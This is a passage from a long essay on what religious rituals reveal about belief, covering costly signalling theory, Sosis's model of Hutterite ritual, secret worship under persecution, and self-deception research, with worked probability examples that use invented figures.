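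In *Religious actions convey pro-social intent* (2016), a news release about the research, Power says that regular worship often does more for a person's standing than "big, extreme acts". This is surprising if a ritual is informative because of how much it demands of people. One possible reason is that the hours spent at the temple demand more in total than a single firewalk. Power recorded only whether people attended at least weekly, so her data cannot show whether this is right.

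The villagers suggested another reason. They admired the dramatic acts but knew that people could use them to build *perumai*, or "bigness", so they watched for performers who seemed to want glory more than to honour the deity. They did not have the same doubts about people who turned up every week. In terms of the rule, firewalking has a high c but also a high s, and the villagers were allowing for s.

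*Discerning devotion* also reports that in the short term, people who performed the greater and more demanding acts at the annual Hindu festival gained slightly in reputation for being physically strong and hardworking, the qualities that an ordeal shows most directly. Over the long term, villagers regarded those who invested more in religious life as more devout, and also as more generous and considerate.

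Observers also interpret the same act differently depending on who performs it. Two women fell while crossing the hot coals. One had few friends, and the village decided that the goddess had rejected her because of her family's wrongdoing. The other had many friends, and the village attributed her fall to devotion, which raised her standing. In *Reputational Poverty Traps & the reproduction of social inequality*, Power describes a model she built with two colleagues to explore such cases. In the model, public acts are informative on average, but low-quality people with high social standing can pass as better than they are, while high-quality people with low standing struggle to improve their reputation.

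### Whether the performers deserve their reputation

Power's reputational data show what villagers think of people who perform rituals, and the villagers may be wrong. She also found that regular worshippers were more likely to give other villagers support of every kind. But this may be partly because villagers turn to people they already consider generous, which gives those people more chances to help.

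Northover and colleagues find the same gap across the literature. They think the best-supported claim is that people consider members of their own group who practise its religion especially trustworthy, but they find the evidence on whether religious people actually are more trustworthy inconclusive. For example, followers of the Afro-Brazilian religion Candomblé who practised more gave more to a pot shared with members of their own congregation. But the hours that Christians in New Zealand reported spending on religious practice had no significant relationship with their generosity to other Christians. In Mauritius and on the Pacific island of Tanna, researchers let people secretly cheat a distant member of their own religion out of money. Only two of the five religious practices the researchers asked about were associated with fairer play.

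Even the positive results may not show that rituals reveal character. At a Hindu festival in Mauritius, some participants pierced their skin with hooks, dragged carts attached to the hooks for over four hours and then climbed a mountain barefoot. Afterwards, they gave more to a temple than people who had only prayed and sung. But people who had only watched the ordeal gave at least as much as the participants. If the ordeal revealed who was already generous, the participants should have given more than the spectators. It seems more likely that the event made both groups more generous.

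Observers also seem to care less about cost than the theory suggests. Northover and colleagues describe two experiments in which Americans read about Samir, a Muslim student who eats only halal food. In one version he rides the bus for an hour each way to an expensive shop, and in another he has a cheap shop five minutes away. Participants trusted him only slightly more when his diet was costly (by 0.10 and 0.15 standard deviations), and neither difference was statistically significant. They trusted him significantly less if he broke the rules. They may simply have cared whether Samir kept his commitments.

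Most of this research concerns trust and generosity, and few of the studies measured belief separately from practice. One exception is an experiment with 48 participants at a German university, in which people could return money to a player who had trusted them with it. People who scored higher on ritual and religious experience returned more, but there was no such effect for belief. The study is too small to establish much, but it fits the idea that someone's rituals can indicate how they will treat others without indicating whether they believe the doctrine.

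### How displays pass on belief

Lanman studied how religious displays affect people who grow up watching them. His online survey included questions about how often people's parents had attended services, whether their parents had kept their fasts, and whether religious leaders had made sacrifices. Theists had an average exposure score of 20.21, compared with 10.43 for non-theists. Among people whose parents believed in God or some other supernatural agency, theists averaged 21.00 and non-theists 11.80, so having believing parents does not fully explain the difference.

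The survey had over 2,000 respondents, but they chose to take part, and many came from atheist groups and websites. The test statistics Lanman reports imply that only about 30 of the 674 people in his main comparison were theists. Respondents also had to recall their childhoods, and an atheist who left religion because of its hypocrisy may remember fewer sincere displays than there were. Lanman acknowledges that the sample isn't representative and that the result cannot establish causation.

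Some commenters reasoned as Henrich would expect. A young atheist said her mother claimed to be a Christian but, as far as the daughter knew, never prayed or went to services. "It's hard for me to believe that she actually believes it," she said. Lanman had a related experience at a women's Bible study near St. Louis. As the group held hands and prayed for a child with drug-addicted parents, their faces and voices convinced him of their sincerity, and he suddenly believed in God, though the belief faded after he went outside.

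If Lanman is right, displays help people acquire beliefs, but that doesn't mean the people who produce the displays are believers. He makes this point with Daniel Chen's research on the Indonesian financial crisis of the late 1990s. The households worst hit by the crisis were the most likely to increase their attendance at communal Qur'an study, where people gave donations that could go to those in need. Northover and colleagues report that households that increased their attendance were 49% less likely to need credit or charity to get food four months later. The figure was 23% for households whose attendance stayed the same, and 6% for those that never went.

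Hardship did not have this effect on religious practice in places where people could borrow from banks or microfinance institutions. Lanman takes this as strong evidence that many people were attending for material support. It is good evidence, but people who can get a loan are also less frightened, so the others may have been turning to God out of fear. Even those who attended for material support were still giving a display that could persuade their children, so people like Dee or Ben could raise a generation like Ana.

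### Commitment and belief

Reputation makes public ritual weaker evidence of belief than the same ritual performed alone. In the invented figures for the solitary fast, believers were 1.5 times as likely to keep the fast as people who only value belief, and 18 times as likely as the indifferent. Suppose that when neighbours are watching, 95% of believers keep the fast, along with 85% of people who only value belief and 60% of the indifferent. These likelihood ratios then fall to about 1.1 and 1.6.

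Religions differ in how much observers try to infer belief from ritual. Northover and colleagues note that some Jewish traditions expect members to practise regardless of what they believe, so other members may take a ritual as a sign of loyalty and not ask about belief. Protestants tend to care more that a person's conduct matches their convictions.

Reputational motives weaken public ritual less as evidence of commitment than as evidence of belief. Someone who attends every week for years to earn their neighbours' respect shows that they value that respect. This gives them a reason to stay and to keep their promises, which is much of what the neighbours wanted to know. They may do all this without believing that God exists.

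## What does a costly ritual show when nobody is watching?

Dee, who neither believes in God nor values belief, takes part in her community's rituals only for her neighbours' good opinion. A prayer that nobody sees wouldn't improve their opinion of her, so she doesn't pray in private. Someone who still prays or fasts when nobody is watching must have a reason other than reputation, and the natural guess is that they expect something from God. This is the argument for treating private ritual as evidence of belief.

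The argument rules out Dee, but not Ben, who fasts alone because being a believer matters to him, or Cy, who fasts for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. To conclude that a solitary worshipper believes, an observer needs a reason to think that people like Ben and Cy are rare, or that they give up the ritual when they are alone. The anthropologist Richard Sosis developed a model of costly ritual that includes private ritual, and it might provide such a reason.

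### Sosis's model

Sosis (2003), in *Why Aren't We All Hutterites?*, starts with a puzzle about the Hutterites, a Christian group whose members live communally in colonies in North America. They have many children, which evolutionary biologists count as success. They also fast, worship daily, pray before and after three communal meals a day, and do without radios, jewellery, tobacco and musical instruments. An outsider could do all this without believing the doctrine. If the benefits of membership outweigh the burdens, more outsiders should join and pretend to believe, but little more than fifty adults converted in a century.

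Sosis imagines a population of two groups. Believers accept a doctrine that tells them to help each other, while sceptics pursue their own interests. Both groups need to cooperate to make a living, but sceptics have to do more to watch each other and punish cheats. Believers are therefore better off, and a sceptic would gain by joining them, professing the doctrine and leaving the work to others.

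Requiring a ritual of everyone who joins won't keep sceptics out if the ritual is equally hard for everyone. Sosis's solution is that people perceive the burden differently. An hour of prayer takes an hour from anyone, but a sceptic thinks about what else they could have done with it. Someone convinced that breaking a fast leads to eternal damnation hardly feels that they are giving anything up by fasting, because they believe they would lose more by eating.

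The ritual requirements are stable when

believer's public cost + believer's private cost < extra benefit of membership < sceptic's public cost

The extra benefit is what a person would gain by belonging to the believers minus what they would gain by belonging to the sceptics. All the costs are as the person perceives them.

Suppose membership is worth an extra 8, public ritual costs a believer 2 and a sceptic 10, and private ritual costs a believer another 3. A believer who joins gains 8 − 5, or 3. A sceptic who joined and skipped the private ritual would lose 2, so sceptics stay away. If public ritual cost a sceptic only 6, a sceptic would gain 2 by joining, and free-riders would join. Sosis expects the group to respond by demanding more, until sceptics no longer gain by pretending. It cannot demand too much, because believers would be better off leaving if private ritual cost them more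 than 6.

Sosis thinks members tempted to leave are a greater threat to groups like the Hutterites than outsiders who want to get in. The same inequality covers both cases. A member who has begun to doubt, and who could earn a good living in town, finds the rituals more and more burdensome and eventually leaves. Hutterite colonies lose only about 2% of their members, which Sosis attributes partly to an upbringing that leaves them with few prospects elsewhere.

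### What the model takes for granted

Sosis assumes in his model that only believers perform private rituals, since a sceptic loses nothing by skipping them. This is a reasonable assumption about Dee, but Sosis doesn't test it. Because the model starts from this assumption, it can't be evidence that people who pray alone are believers.

The model also doesn't account for Ben. Sosis accepts that believers and sceptics are two ends of a continuum, and he hopes later models will treat belief as a matter of degree. That change still wouldn't account for Ben, because his degree of belief puts him firmly among the sceptics, who never fast alone in this model.

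Suppose we add Ben, and he perceives the same costs as a believer, 2 and 3, because he thinks a decent person does these things gladly. He gains 3 by joining, like anyone else, and is just as loyal. A group could satisfy Sosis's inequality with any number of members like Ben, and it would have no reason to identify them.

Sosis also uses the model to explain why religions demand private ritual they can't enforce. He argues that because only believers bear the cost of private ritual, a group is stable only if sceptics find the public rituals much more costly than believers do. That is true, but it doesn't show that private ritual makes the group more stable. In the example, dropping private ritual gives 2 < 8 < 10, which is stable by a wider margin.

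Private ritual would help if it changed one of the other numbers, such as the cost of public worship. Suppose public worship costs members 7 if they never pray alone and 2 if they do. If private prayer costs 3, it lowers their total cost from 7 to 5. Sosis thinks something like this happens because people who pray where nobody could have made them do it cannot attribute it to group pressure, so they conclude that they are committed. But if private ritual helps to convince people, some of those performing it are not yet convinced, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that only believers perform it.

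### Do believers find ritual less costly?

The other part of the model, that believers perceive lower costs, went largely untested for two decades. Kundtová Klocová, Kundt and colleagues tested it in *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius* (2025), using the Thaipusam Kavadi, a festival at which Tamil Hindus pierce their skin and carry heavy decorated altars in a procession that lasts for hours. They showed Tamil Hindus and Christians a photograph of a person either taking part or hiking with a heavy backpack, and asked them to imagine doing the same. In all, 369 people finished the survey.

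Tamils expected the ritual to involve less pain and effort than Christians did, but to cost more money. According to the researchers' statistical model, a Tamil participant had a 77% chance of answering that the ritual would hurt only a little or not at all, compared with 41% for a Christian. The chance of estimating the cost at more than 4,000 Mauritian rupees was 76% for Tamils and 54% for Christians. Even the answers about pain are doubtful evidence for Sosis, because Tamils regard showing pain during the ritual as a sign of insincere motives, and some may have given the answer that a devout person ought to give. Kundtová Klocová and her co-authors also point to earlier experiments in Spain and the United States, in which Christians rated religious signals as more costly than secular participants did.

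The two groups differed more consistently over the benefits. Tamils thought the ritual more likely to cure an illness, solve money troubles, purify a person and drive away evil spirits than Christians did. On money troubles, the most common answer among Tamils was that it would certainly help. Christians don't take part in the ritual, but their most common answer was still "quite likely". The researchers conclude that outsiders may stay away because they expect less from the ritual, rather than because they think it costs more. Sosis had allowed for this in a note saying that believers may count rewards in the afterlife that sceptics leave out.

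This helps the argument from private ritual. In the rule pB + s + v > c, believers would be people with a high pB rather than a low c, and pB is the same when nobody is watching, because a cure or a place in heaven doesn't depend on an audience. But participants in the study only imagined a public procession, and the study compared Tamils with Christians, who differ in much besides what they believe. It didn't distinguish Tamils who believe in the god Murugan from Tamils who think it good to believe in him.

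Other recent work suggests that cost alone doesn't keep pretenders out. LEVYNA, a laboratory at Masaryk University in Brno that studies religion experimentally, describes three studies by Martin Lang and four colleagues, with 1,341 participants. In the first, which used an artificial setting, committed people ended up together because they overestimated how much the signal would benefit them, but free-riders who faked the signal earned the most. In the second, very costly religious signals deterred outsiders, and in the third, committed members again expected additional benefits from religious signals. A conference poster by Kundtova Klocova (2024), on a similar experiment, reports that a difference in estimated benefits separated cooperators from free-riders only when the signal's cost was low. The review *Costly Signaling as an Integral Part of the Systemic Approach to Religion* concludes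 that research on religion only partly supports the core signalling model, and that little is known about how costly signals interact with supernatural beliefs. The theory therefore gives only weak support for inferring belief from private ritual.

### Other reasons to pray alone

Even if we knew that believers pray in private, we would need to know how often nonbelievers do. Boyer and Liénard argue in *Ingredients of ‘rituals’ and their cognitive underpinnings* (2020) that the word "ritual" covers quite different kinds of behaviour, which depend on different mental mechanisms. If they are right, a single motive is unlikely to explain all private ritual.

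Some people pray at bedtime because they always have. LEVYNA's *New paper in Trends in Cognitive Sciences* (2026) summarises a theory of how such a ritual can last. People may repeat a ritual because it has previously brought them comfort or approval, without any settled view of what it achieves. Or they may reason from what their culture has taught them about its effects. Someone who prays for the first reason could lose their belief in God and carry on praying. Habit can also make a demanding rule easy to keep. Sosis quotes Rabbi Joseph Telushkin, who grew up in a kosher home and says that lobster and shrimp have never tempted him. We can therefore learn almost nothing about his beliefs from the fact that he avoids them when he is alone. Habit is a less convincing explanation of a fast, since people who fast regularly still notice a day without food.

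Fear is another reason. Liénard (2021) connects ritual with a mental system for taking precautions against possible threats. An anxious person doubts whether they took the precaution properly and repeats it. Concentrating on each small movement fills their working memory, which gives them some relief from the worrying thought but strengthens it in the long run. Risen, Xygalatas and Inzlicht likewise list controlling emotion as one of three main functions of ritual. A man waiting for biopsy results may repeat a prayer and feel calmer without having decided whether anyone hears it. But frightened believers pray too, so his prayer is poor evidence either way. A prayer of thanks on an ordinary day is more informative, because fear doesn't explain it.

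Cy's reason, a small chance of a large reward, may be more common than the comparison with Pascal makes it sound. LEVYNA's *Pain and suffering as part of religious life* describes fieldwork by Maňo and Xygalatas among three Hindu communities in Mauritius, where people promise to perform a ritual in return for help. They look for a ritual whose cost is in proportion to what they need, almost as if they were agreeing a contract. A mother whose child is dangerously ill might make such a promise while thinking it very unlikely that any god will hear, because the stakes are so high. Whether she keeps the promise afterwards, when the child is well and nobody else knows about it, is better evidence. The gamble is over by then, so she gains little by paying unless she thinks somebody is owed. (The recovery may have convinced her, of course, in which case keeping the promise shows what she believes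 now and not what she believed when she made it.)

Many rituals that look private have some audience. A husband notices whether the bread has gone, and a friend asks the next day how the fast went. Sosis mentions people who go to church to keep harmony in the family and ignore their other religious obligations. When the family shares a kitchen, harmony may require keeping the dietary rules as well. A small chance of discovery can be enough. If the damage to a woman's reputation from being caught eating would be 20 times as bad for her as the fast, a 5% chance of being caught gives her as much reason to fast as the hunger gives her to eat. *A comparison of self-report, systematic observation and third-party judgments of church attendance* (Shaver, White and colleagues, 2021) describes a Fijian village where a wooden drum summoned everyone to prayer four times a day, including at midnight.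 A villager who carried on mending a net at noon could expect somebody to notice.

The remaining explanation is that people perform a ritual to convince themselves, or to keep thinking of themselves as believers. This weakens the argument more than the other explanations do. Habit and fear lead both believers and unbelievers to pray, which makes it harder to tell them apart. Self-persuasion appeals particularly to people who think it good to believe but suspect that they don't. Privacy helps them because they can't attribute the ritual to pressure from others.

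### How much a private prayer is worth

All this should affect how much an observer's opinion changes. The table uses invented figures to compare believers with people who only value belief. The observer starts out thinking a person is equally likely to be either.

| What the observer learns | Believers who do it | People who only value belief who do it | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the person believes |
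|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attends public worship | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 0.53 |
| Prays in private | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Prays in private, where self-persuasion is common | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.55 |

As with the solitary fast, the result depends on how many people who only value belief also pray in private. In the second row, private prayer is much better evidence than public worship, even though fewer believers do it. It is hardly more informative than going to church in the third row.

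Learning that someone doesn't pray in private lowers the probability that they believe. With the figures in the second row, 40% of believers and 80% of the others don't pray in private, so the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.33. With the figures in the third row, it falls only to 0.44.

Each further night of prayer adds less evidence about what someone believes, because their motives tend to last. Someone who prays on Monday because they want to be a believer still wants to be one on Tuesday. If one night's prayer has a likelihood ratio of 3, a week of prayers would have a ratio of 3⁷, or 2,187, only if the person's motives changed at random from night to night. After the first few nights, more prayers mostly confirm that the person has some lasting reason to pray, which the observer already knew. An observer would learn more from how the person acts after a change in circumstances, such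 as an illness, a move to a town where nobody knows them, or a quarrel with the church.

### Secret practice under persecution

The argument from private ritual looks most convincing when a government punishes the ritual. Sosis briefly mentions Jews who were forced to adopt a dominant group's religious practices but kept their own beliefs. In Spain, riots in 1391 drove many Jews to accept baptism, and in 1492 the Crown expelled those who still refused. Portugal forced nearly all its Jews to convert in 1497. Some converts and their descendants went to Mass but secretly kept Jewish fasts and Sabbaths at home. Japan's government banned Christianity in 1614, and from the 1620s until the 1850s officials in Nagasaki made residents tread on images of Christ or the Virgin Mary to prove that they were not Christians. Many secret Christians trod on the images, then prayed for forgiveness at home.

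In both countries, people's public acts pointed to one religion and their private acts to another. An observer should usually give more weight to the private acts, less because they are private than because their likelihood depends more on what the person believes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of secret Christians trod on the image when an official ordered them to, as did 99.9% of everyone else. Seeing a villager tread on it would then tell an observer almost nothing, since someone who began with even odds would lower the probability that the villager was a Christian only from 0.5 to 0.49. Refusing would be fifty times as likely from a Christian and would raise the probability to 0.98, so the officials' test could identify martyrs.

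A secret prayer, by contrast, carried a risk and brought no outward reward. Suppose an ordinary fast costs 10, discovery would cost a family 1,000, and the chance of discovery is 2%. The risk would add 20 to the cost of the fast, making it 30, and Ana, Ben and Cy would all give up, since none of them would bear more than 12. Anyone who carried on must have had a much stronger reason than any of the three.

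It need not have been a stronger belief. Persecution can make belonging to a people matter more, and a woman in Lisbon might have kept the fast of Yom Kippur because her grandmother had risked her life to keep it. The Japanese case gives this reading some support. Hidden Christians went without priests for over two centuries, and some of their prayers became strings of altered Latin and Portuguese that the reciters could not understand. After the government stopped enforcing the ban in 1873, many rejoined the Catholic Church, but others declined and kept the rituals they had inherited. Generations of secret recitation are very strong evidence that these families were committed to something, but much weaker evidence about which Catholic doctrines they took to be true, because the words no longer conveyed those doctrines to them.

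Inquisitors in Spain and Portugal also had to infer belief from conduct, and they took private conduct very seriously. They told people to report signs of secret Judaism, such as putting on clean linen for the Sabbath or refusing pork. A convert's daughter who had never eaten pork might just have found it disgusting, as Telushkin might find shrimp, but the inquisitors would still have counted it against her. Historians disagree about how many of the accused practised Judaism, because much of the evidence comes from denunciations by servants and neighbours and from confessions by people who feared for their lives.

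### Relying on what people report

A similar difficulty affects peaceful communities. If nobody else sees a ritual, outsiders usually learn about it only because the person tells them, and a report of a prayer is weaker evidence than the prayer itself would be.

Shaver and colleagues tested how accurately people report their attendance at a public ritual. In April 2010, nearly all the adults in a Fijian village of about 90 people filled in a survey that included a question about how often they went to church. Over the next eight months, Shaver and a research assistant sat at the back during 48 services and recorded who was there. Apart from the assistant, only the minister, a church elder and the chief knew that attendance was being recorded.

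Nobody had answered "rarely" or "never". On average, villagers went to 55% of the services they could have attended, and the least frequent churchgoer went to 21%. Those who said they went every time had an estimated 65% chance of being at any given service, compared with 48% for those who said "sometimes". The link between reported and observed attendance was weak enough that it might have been due to chance.

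The villagers judged each other's attendance better than their own. Shaver and colleagues asked them to name the five men and five women who went to church most. Someone whom nobody named had a 47% chance of attending a service, and the person with the most nominations had a 93% chance. When the researchers put self-reported attendance, a questionnaire on religious commitment and the neighbours' nominations into one model, most of the predictive power came from the nominations. The comparison favoured the neighbours, though, because they answered in November, after most of the services had taken place, whereas people had described their own attendance before the counting began and without being told what period to consider.

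Women with several young children at home were especially likely to overstate their attendance. Shaver and his co-authors suggest that these women may have been reporting how often they would go if they had fewer children to look after. If so, they answered according to the kind of churchgoer they thought they were, and we would expect Ben to answer a question about his prayers in the same way.

Neighbours were the best source of information in the Fijian study, but they can't observe private prayer. That leaves what people say about themselves, and people who think it good to be a believer have an obvious motive to exaggerate. In the earlier invented example, 60% of believers and 20% of people who only value belief pray in private. If 70% of the believers and 55% of the others say they do, hearing someone say so gives a likelihood ratio of less than 1.3, whereas seeing them pray would give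 a ratio of 3. The observer's probability that the person believes should then rise from 0.5 to 0.56 instead of 0.75.

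## Can people perform a ritual to convince themselves?

People who exaggerate how often they pray may be trying to impress a neighbour or a researcher. Someone who prays alone has nobody else to impress, but may still draw conclusions about themselves from having prayed. A woman who wonders whether she has lost her faith might pray tonight so that tomorrow she can think of herself as a person who prays.

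*Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes a doctoral student who had little to show for six years of work. Over sherry with friends, she announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. One of them laughed and said she never would, and she threw her drink in his face. She may have convinced herself by repeating the claim, reasoning that she wouldn't say it unless it were true. Or she may have known how bad things were and felt compelled to say the opposite.

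Private prayer can work in several ways. Praying may change what a person believes even if they never meant it to. They may choose to pray because praying will give them evidence about themselves. Or they may pray instead of asking whether the doctrine is true. These processes can occur together, but each makes the prayer evidence of something different.

### When acting changes what someone believes

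The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. They can't undo the act, so they often change the belief. In one experiment, he and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on very dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter of a turn at a time, then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, students paid $1 later rated their enjoyment at 1.35 on average, compared with −0.05 for those paid $20. Festinger explained that $1, unlike $20, was not a good reason to lie, so the students who received it changed their opinion to fit what they had said.

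Daryl Bem thought the result could be explained without the discomfort. In his theory of self-perception, people who are unsure what they feel infer their attitudes as an outsider would, from what they do and the circumstances. An outsider who hears a student praise the tasks for $1 will guess that the student liked them, and Bem argued that the student makes the same guess.

The two theories fit different people best. A convinced atheist who recites a creed to please a dying parent has a clear belief that conflicts with her words, so she may feel dissonance. A man who has never been sure what he believes may feel no conflict and conclude from his years of praying that he must believe in God.

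Both theories imply that an act changes beliefs more when nobody forced it, which is now in doubt. Sosis relied on a similar idea when he suggested that private ritual persuades people because they can't attribute it to group pressure. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) coordinated 39 laboratories to replicate a standard dissonance experiment with 4,898 participants, some of whom wrote essays arguing against their own opinions. Their opinions shifted towards what they had written, compared with people who wrote about something neutral, but as far as the researchers could tell, they shifted no more when the instructions stressed that writing the essay was voluntary. If prayer works like these essays, it may make people somewhat more inclined to believe whether they pray alone by choice or in a school chapel because they have to.

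### Choosing an act for what it reveals

In dissonance and self-perception, the change of belief is a side effect. Self-signalling means acting partly *for* what the act will tell oneself about the kind of person one is. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec published a model of it in the 1990s, and Mijović-Prelec and Prelec extended it to self-deception. It applies to characteristics that matter to a person, that they can't discover by looking inward, and that their choices may reveal. A person with characteristic *t* chooses the act *x* with the highest total value:

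V(x) = u(x, t) + λ Σ w(t′) q(t′ | x)

The outcome utility, u(x, t), is what the person would get from *x* even if they had no choice about it. The rest is diagnostic utility, the value of what the person learns about themselves from the choice. The term q(t′ | x) is the probability they give to having characteristic t′ after seeing themselves do *x*, w(t′) is how good or bad it would feel to discover they had it, and λ is how much such discoveries count in the decision.

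Suppose Eli isn't sure whether, deep down, he believes in God. Ben is sure that he doesn't, so he can learn from praying that he is loyal or disciplined, but not that he believes. If Yudkowsky is right that people who only value belief seldom admit it to themselves, people like Eli will far outnumber people like Ben. Eli gives himself a 0.5 chance of being a believer. Discovering that he was a believer would be worth 20 to him, and that he was a doubter, 0. λ is 1. Saying a bedtime prayer has an outcome utility of 1 for a believer and −4 for a doubter, who only loses sleep by it. Not praying has an outcome utility of 0.

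Suppose Eli is in fact a doubter. What he does depends on how he interprets his own conduct, and the model allows two possibilities.

He may take his prayer at face value, unaware that he is praying to convince himself that he believes. A doubter would have no reason to give up sleep to pray, so he concludes that he is a believer. Praying is therefore worth −4 + 20, or 16, so he prays and goes to bed convinced.

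Or he may be fully aware of his motive and discount the prayer accordingly. He knows that a doubter in his position would also pray, so praying leaves his probability at 0.5, which is worth 10. But only a doubter would skip the prayer, so if he skipped it, he would conclude that he was a doubter, which is worth 0. Praying is worth −4 + 10, or 6, so he still prays, although the prayer gives him no reassurance.

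Mijović-Prelec and Prelec make the same point about the dissertation. If the student says she will finish on schedule, she may persuade nobody, including herself, but if she says she won't, everyone will believe her. She therefore has to keep saying she will finish, to preserve the uncertainty.

### The cold-water experiment

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts because of what the acts would indicate. They asked 38 undergraduates to keep a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear it. They then told the students that people have one of two types of heart, that one type goes with a longer and healthier life, and that the effect of exercise on tolerance for cold would show which type a person had. They told some students that the healthier heart would increase their tolerance after exercise, and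 others that it would reduce it. After a minute on an exercise bicycle, the students put their arms back in the water.

Most of the students changed in whichever direction indicated a healthy heart. Keeping an arm in cold water can't change the heart a person was born with, so in the model's terms, the students put up with extra pain or stopped before they had to only for the diagnostic utility. According to a 1993 account by the Stanford University News Service, most of them denied trying to influence the result. The few who admitted it were less confident that the test had shown them to be healthy. The students who denied it look like Eli when he takes his prayer at face value, and those who admitted it look like Eli when he discounts it.

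The philosopher Alfred Mele accepts that the students tried to shift their tolerance, but he doesn't think that one part of the mind deceived another. In his view, their wish to be healthy led them both to try and to believe that they weren't trying. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that an ordinary bias only affects how people interpret evidence, whereas these students were manufacturing it. To do that, they must have registered at some level the difference between how long they could naturally have lasted and how long they did last. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the students had a natural limit to register. A student who expected to have a healthy heart, and therefore expected the water to hurt less, might actually have felt less pain.

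Later studies using different tasks support the main finding. *Effort denial in self-deception* reports that women changed how much pain they tolerated when the change would be a good sign for the future quality of their skin, and that their judgements of their own effort changed in the opposite direction. Sloman (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, describes four experiments in which people followed dots on a screen as fast as they could, after learning that speed was a sign of either high or low intelligence. They deceived themselves when the feedback on their speed was vague, but not when it was precise. By this standard, prayer should leave plenty of room for self-deception, since nobody receives precise feedback on how sincerely they prayed.

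### Paying to be right

The students in the cold water gave up only a little comfort. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec wanted to know whether people would deceive themselves when it cost them money, and whether the self-deception would make them feel better.

In one experiment, 85 students at Princeton classified 100 Korean characters, which none of them could read, as more male-like or more female-like. Each answer that matched the majority opinion of an earlier group counted as correct and earned two cents. The students then went through the same characters in a new order, guessing whether each one would be male or female before they saw it and classifying it when it appeared. Correct guesses and correct classifications both earned two cents, and nobody learned their score until the end. Some students also competed for a $40 bonus for the three most accurate guessers, and the others for a $40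 bonus for the three most accurate classifiers.

Suppose a student guesses "male" and then sees a character that she previously classified as female. Calling it male now won't make her guess more accurate, and will probably lose her two cents, but it lets her feel that she guessed correctly. Among students competing for the guessing bonus, 23.4% of classifications changed to match the guess in this way. Only 8.6% changed away from a guess that the earlier classification would have confirmed, which gives a rough indication of how often students just changed their minds. The gap was 14.8 percentage points, compared with 6.6 points (18.3% and 11.7%) among students competing for the classifying bonus.

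The gap was more than twice as large when the bonus depended on the guesses. Guessing "male" might make an ambiguous shape look more male without any self-deception, but that wouldn't easily explain the larger gap.

The students' confidence is more relevant to prayer. On a five-point scale, moderately biased students became more confident when they confirmed a guess. The most biased students confirmed 76% of their guesses, which is implausible for random guesses, but they did not become more confident when they did so. They became somewhat less confident when they had to admit that a guess was wrong. This resembles Eli discounting his prayers, since he gets nothing from praying but would feel worse if he stopped. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers inferred the students' awareness of their bias from how often they confirmed their guesses instead of measuring it, and because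 average confidence did not differ significantly between the strongly biased, moderately biased and unbiased students.

### If I know why I pray, why does it reassure me?

Praying may not reassure me, because avoiding bad news is enough of a reason to pray. This would explain why someone might cling to a nightly prayer that gives them no comfort. It may also explain why Yudkowsky's believers in belief flinch from the thought of giving up a belief that has little effect on what they expect.

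A demanding ritual can still reassure someone who knows exactly why they perform it. Suppose that Eli considers an all-night vigil, which has an outcome utility of −15 for a doubter. If every doubter in his position kept the vigil, keeping it would leave his probability of being a believer at 0.5, which is worth 10, too little to offset the −15. If no doubter kept it, keeping it would prove that he was a believer, which is worth 20, so doubters would start to keep it. In the model's equilibrium, all of the believers and a third of the doubters keep the vigil. Someone who keeps it then has a 0.75 chance of being a believer, which is worth 15 and exactly offsets the −15 for a doubter. So Eli can fully discount the vigil for his motive and still go from 0.5 to 0.75. An outside observer with the same information would reach the same conclusion, because believers are three times as likely as doubters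 to keep the vigil.

The calculation assumes that Eli's deep beliefs are hidden from him but that he knows how believers and doubters behave. Real people probably have only a vague sense of both. Their awareness of their motives also comes and goes. A man who could explain his motive at lunch may not be thinking about it when he kneels at night.

### Ritual as protection from questions

In *Meta-atheism*, the philosopher Georges Rey (2009) argues that many Western adults who know some basic science and sincerely claim to believe in God are deceiving themselves, and know at some level that the claim is false. They need not think it good to believe, since family loyalty or reluctance to abandon a public position may be enough to sustain the claim. They maintain it by not asking questions that would threaten it.

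Rey notes, for example, that scientists study the first three minutes after the Big Bang in detail, but people who say that God created the world giggle when he asks how God did it. Few people who pray for recovery from illness ask for large studies of which prayers work best, as they might if told that soy beans prevent cancer, and none of them expects prayer to cure a wooden leg. Rey also imagines a loving couple, both seriously ill. If the wife went to a luxurious convalescent hospital and the husband could join her in two years, he would be glad for her. If she died and he expected to join her in heaven in two years, he ought to be even happier, but Rey bets that he would grieve like anyone else.

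The husband's grief is weaker evidence than Rey suggests. He could telephone the hospital, and he may not be certain that his wife is in heaven. If his degree of belief in an afterlife is 0.7, he thinks there is a 30% chance that he will never see her again, which is reason enough to grieve. He would then be a less confident believer than he sounds in church, rather than someone who knows at some level that there is no heaven. Rey's broader case also relies on his view that the existence of God is hardly more open a question than the existence of leprechauns, and that intelligent people therefore can't simply be mistaken about it. A reader who thinks the question is more open has less reason to suspect self-deception. *Rey's Meta-Atheism* (2005), a reply, objects that any study of religiousness should also explore its links to emotion and its part in people's identity.

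Rey says he has no quarrel with religious practices such as keeping a sabbath, and his argument is about what people avow. But one of his examples suggests how a ritual can keep people from questioning a claim. He has sat cheerfully through many Passover seders where the company read aloud how God killed the firstborn of Egypt, including the children of prisoners, and he had to think deliberately about the passage to realise that it describes a genocide. In a familiar ceremony, the text, the order of events and the proper responses are fixed, so there is never a natural moment to ask whether the story is true or the conduct in it right. A solitary prayer in set words may have a similar effect, and someone troubled by doubt can repeat it instead of thinking the doubt through.

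If a person prays to convince themselves, we should expect them to pray more when something has shaken their faith. This is very different from praying more as they become more convinced, though the two may be hard to tell apart using only a record of their prayers.

### Pascal's advice

The mathematician Blaise Pascal openly recommended ritual as a way of acquiring belief. In the *Pensées*, notes published in 1670 after his death, he argued that reason cannot settle whether God exists but that everyone has to bet on it. The believer gains an infinitely happy life if God exists and loses little if not. Under the rule from earlier sections, an infinite reward makes pB greater than any finite cost, as long as p isn't zero.

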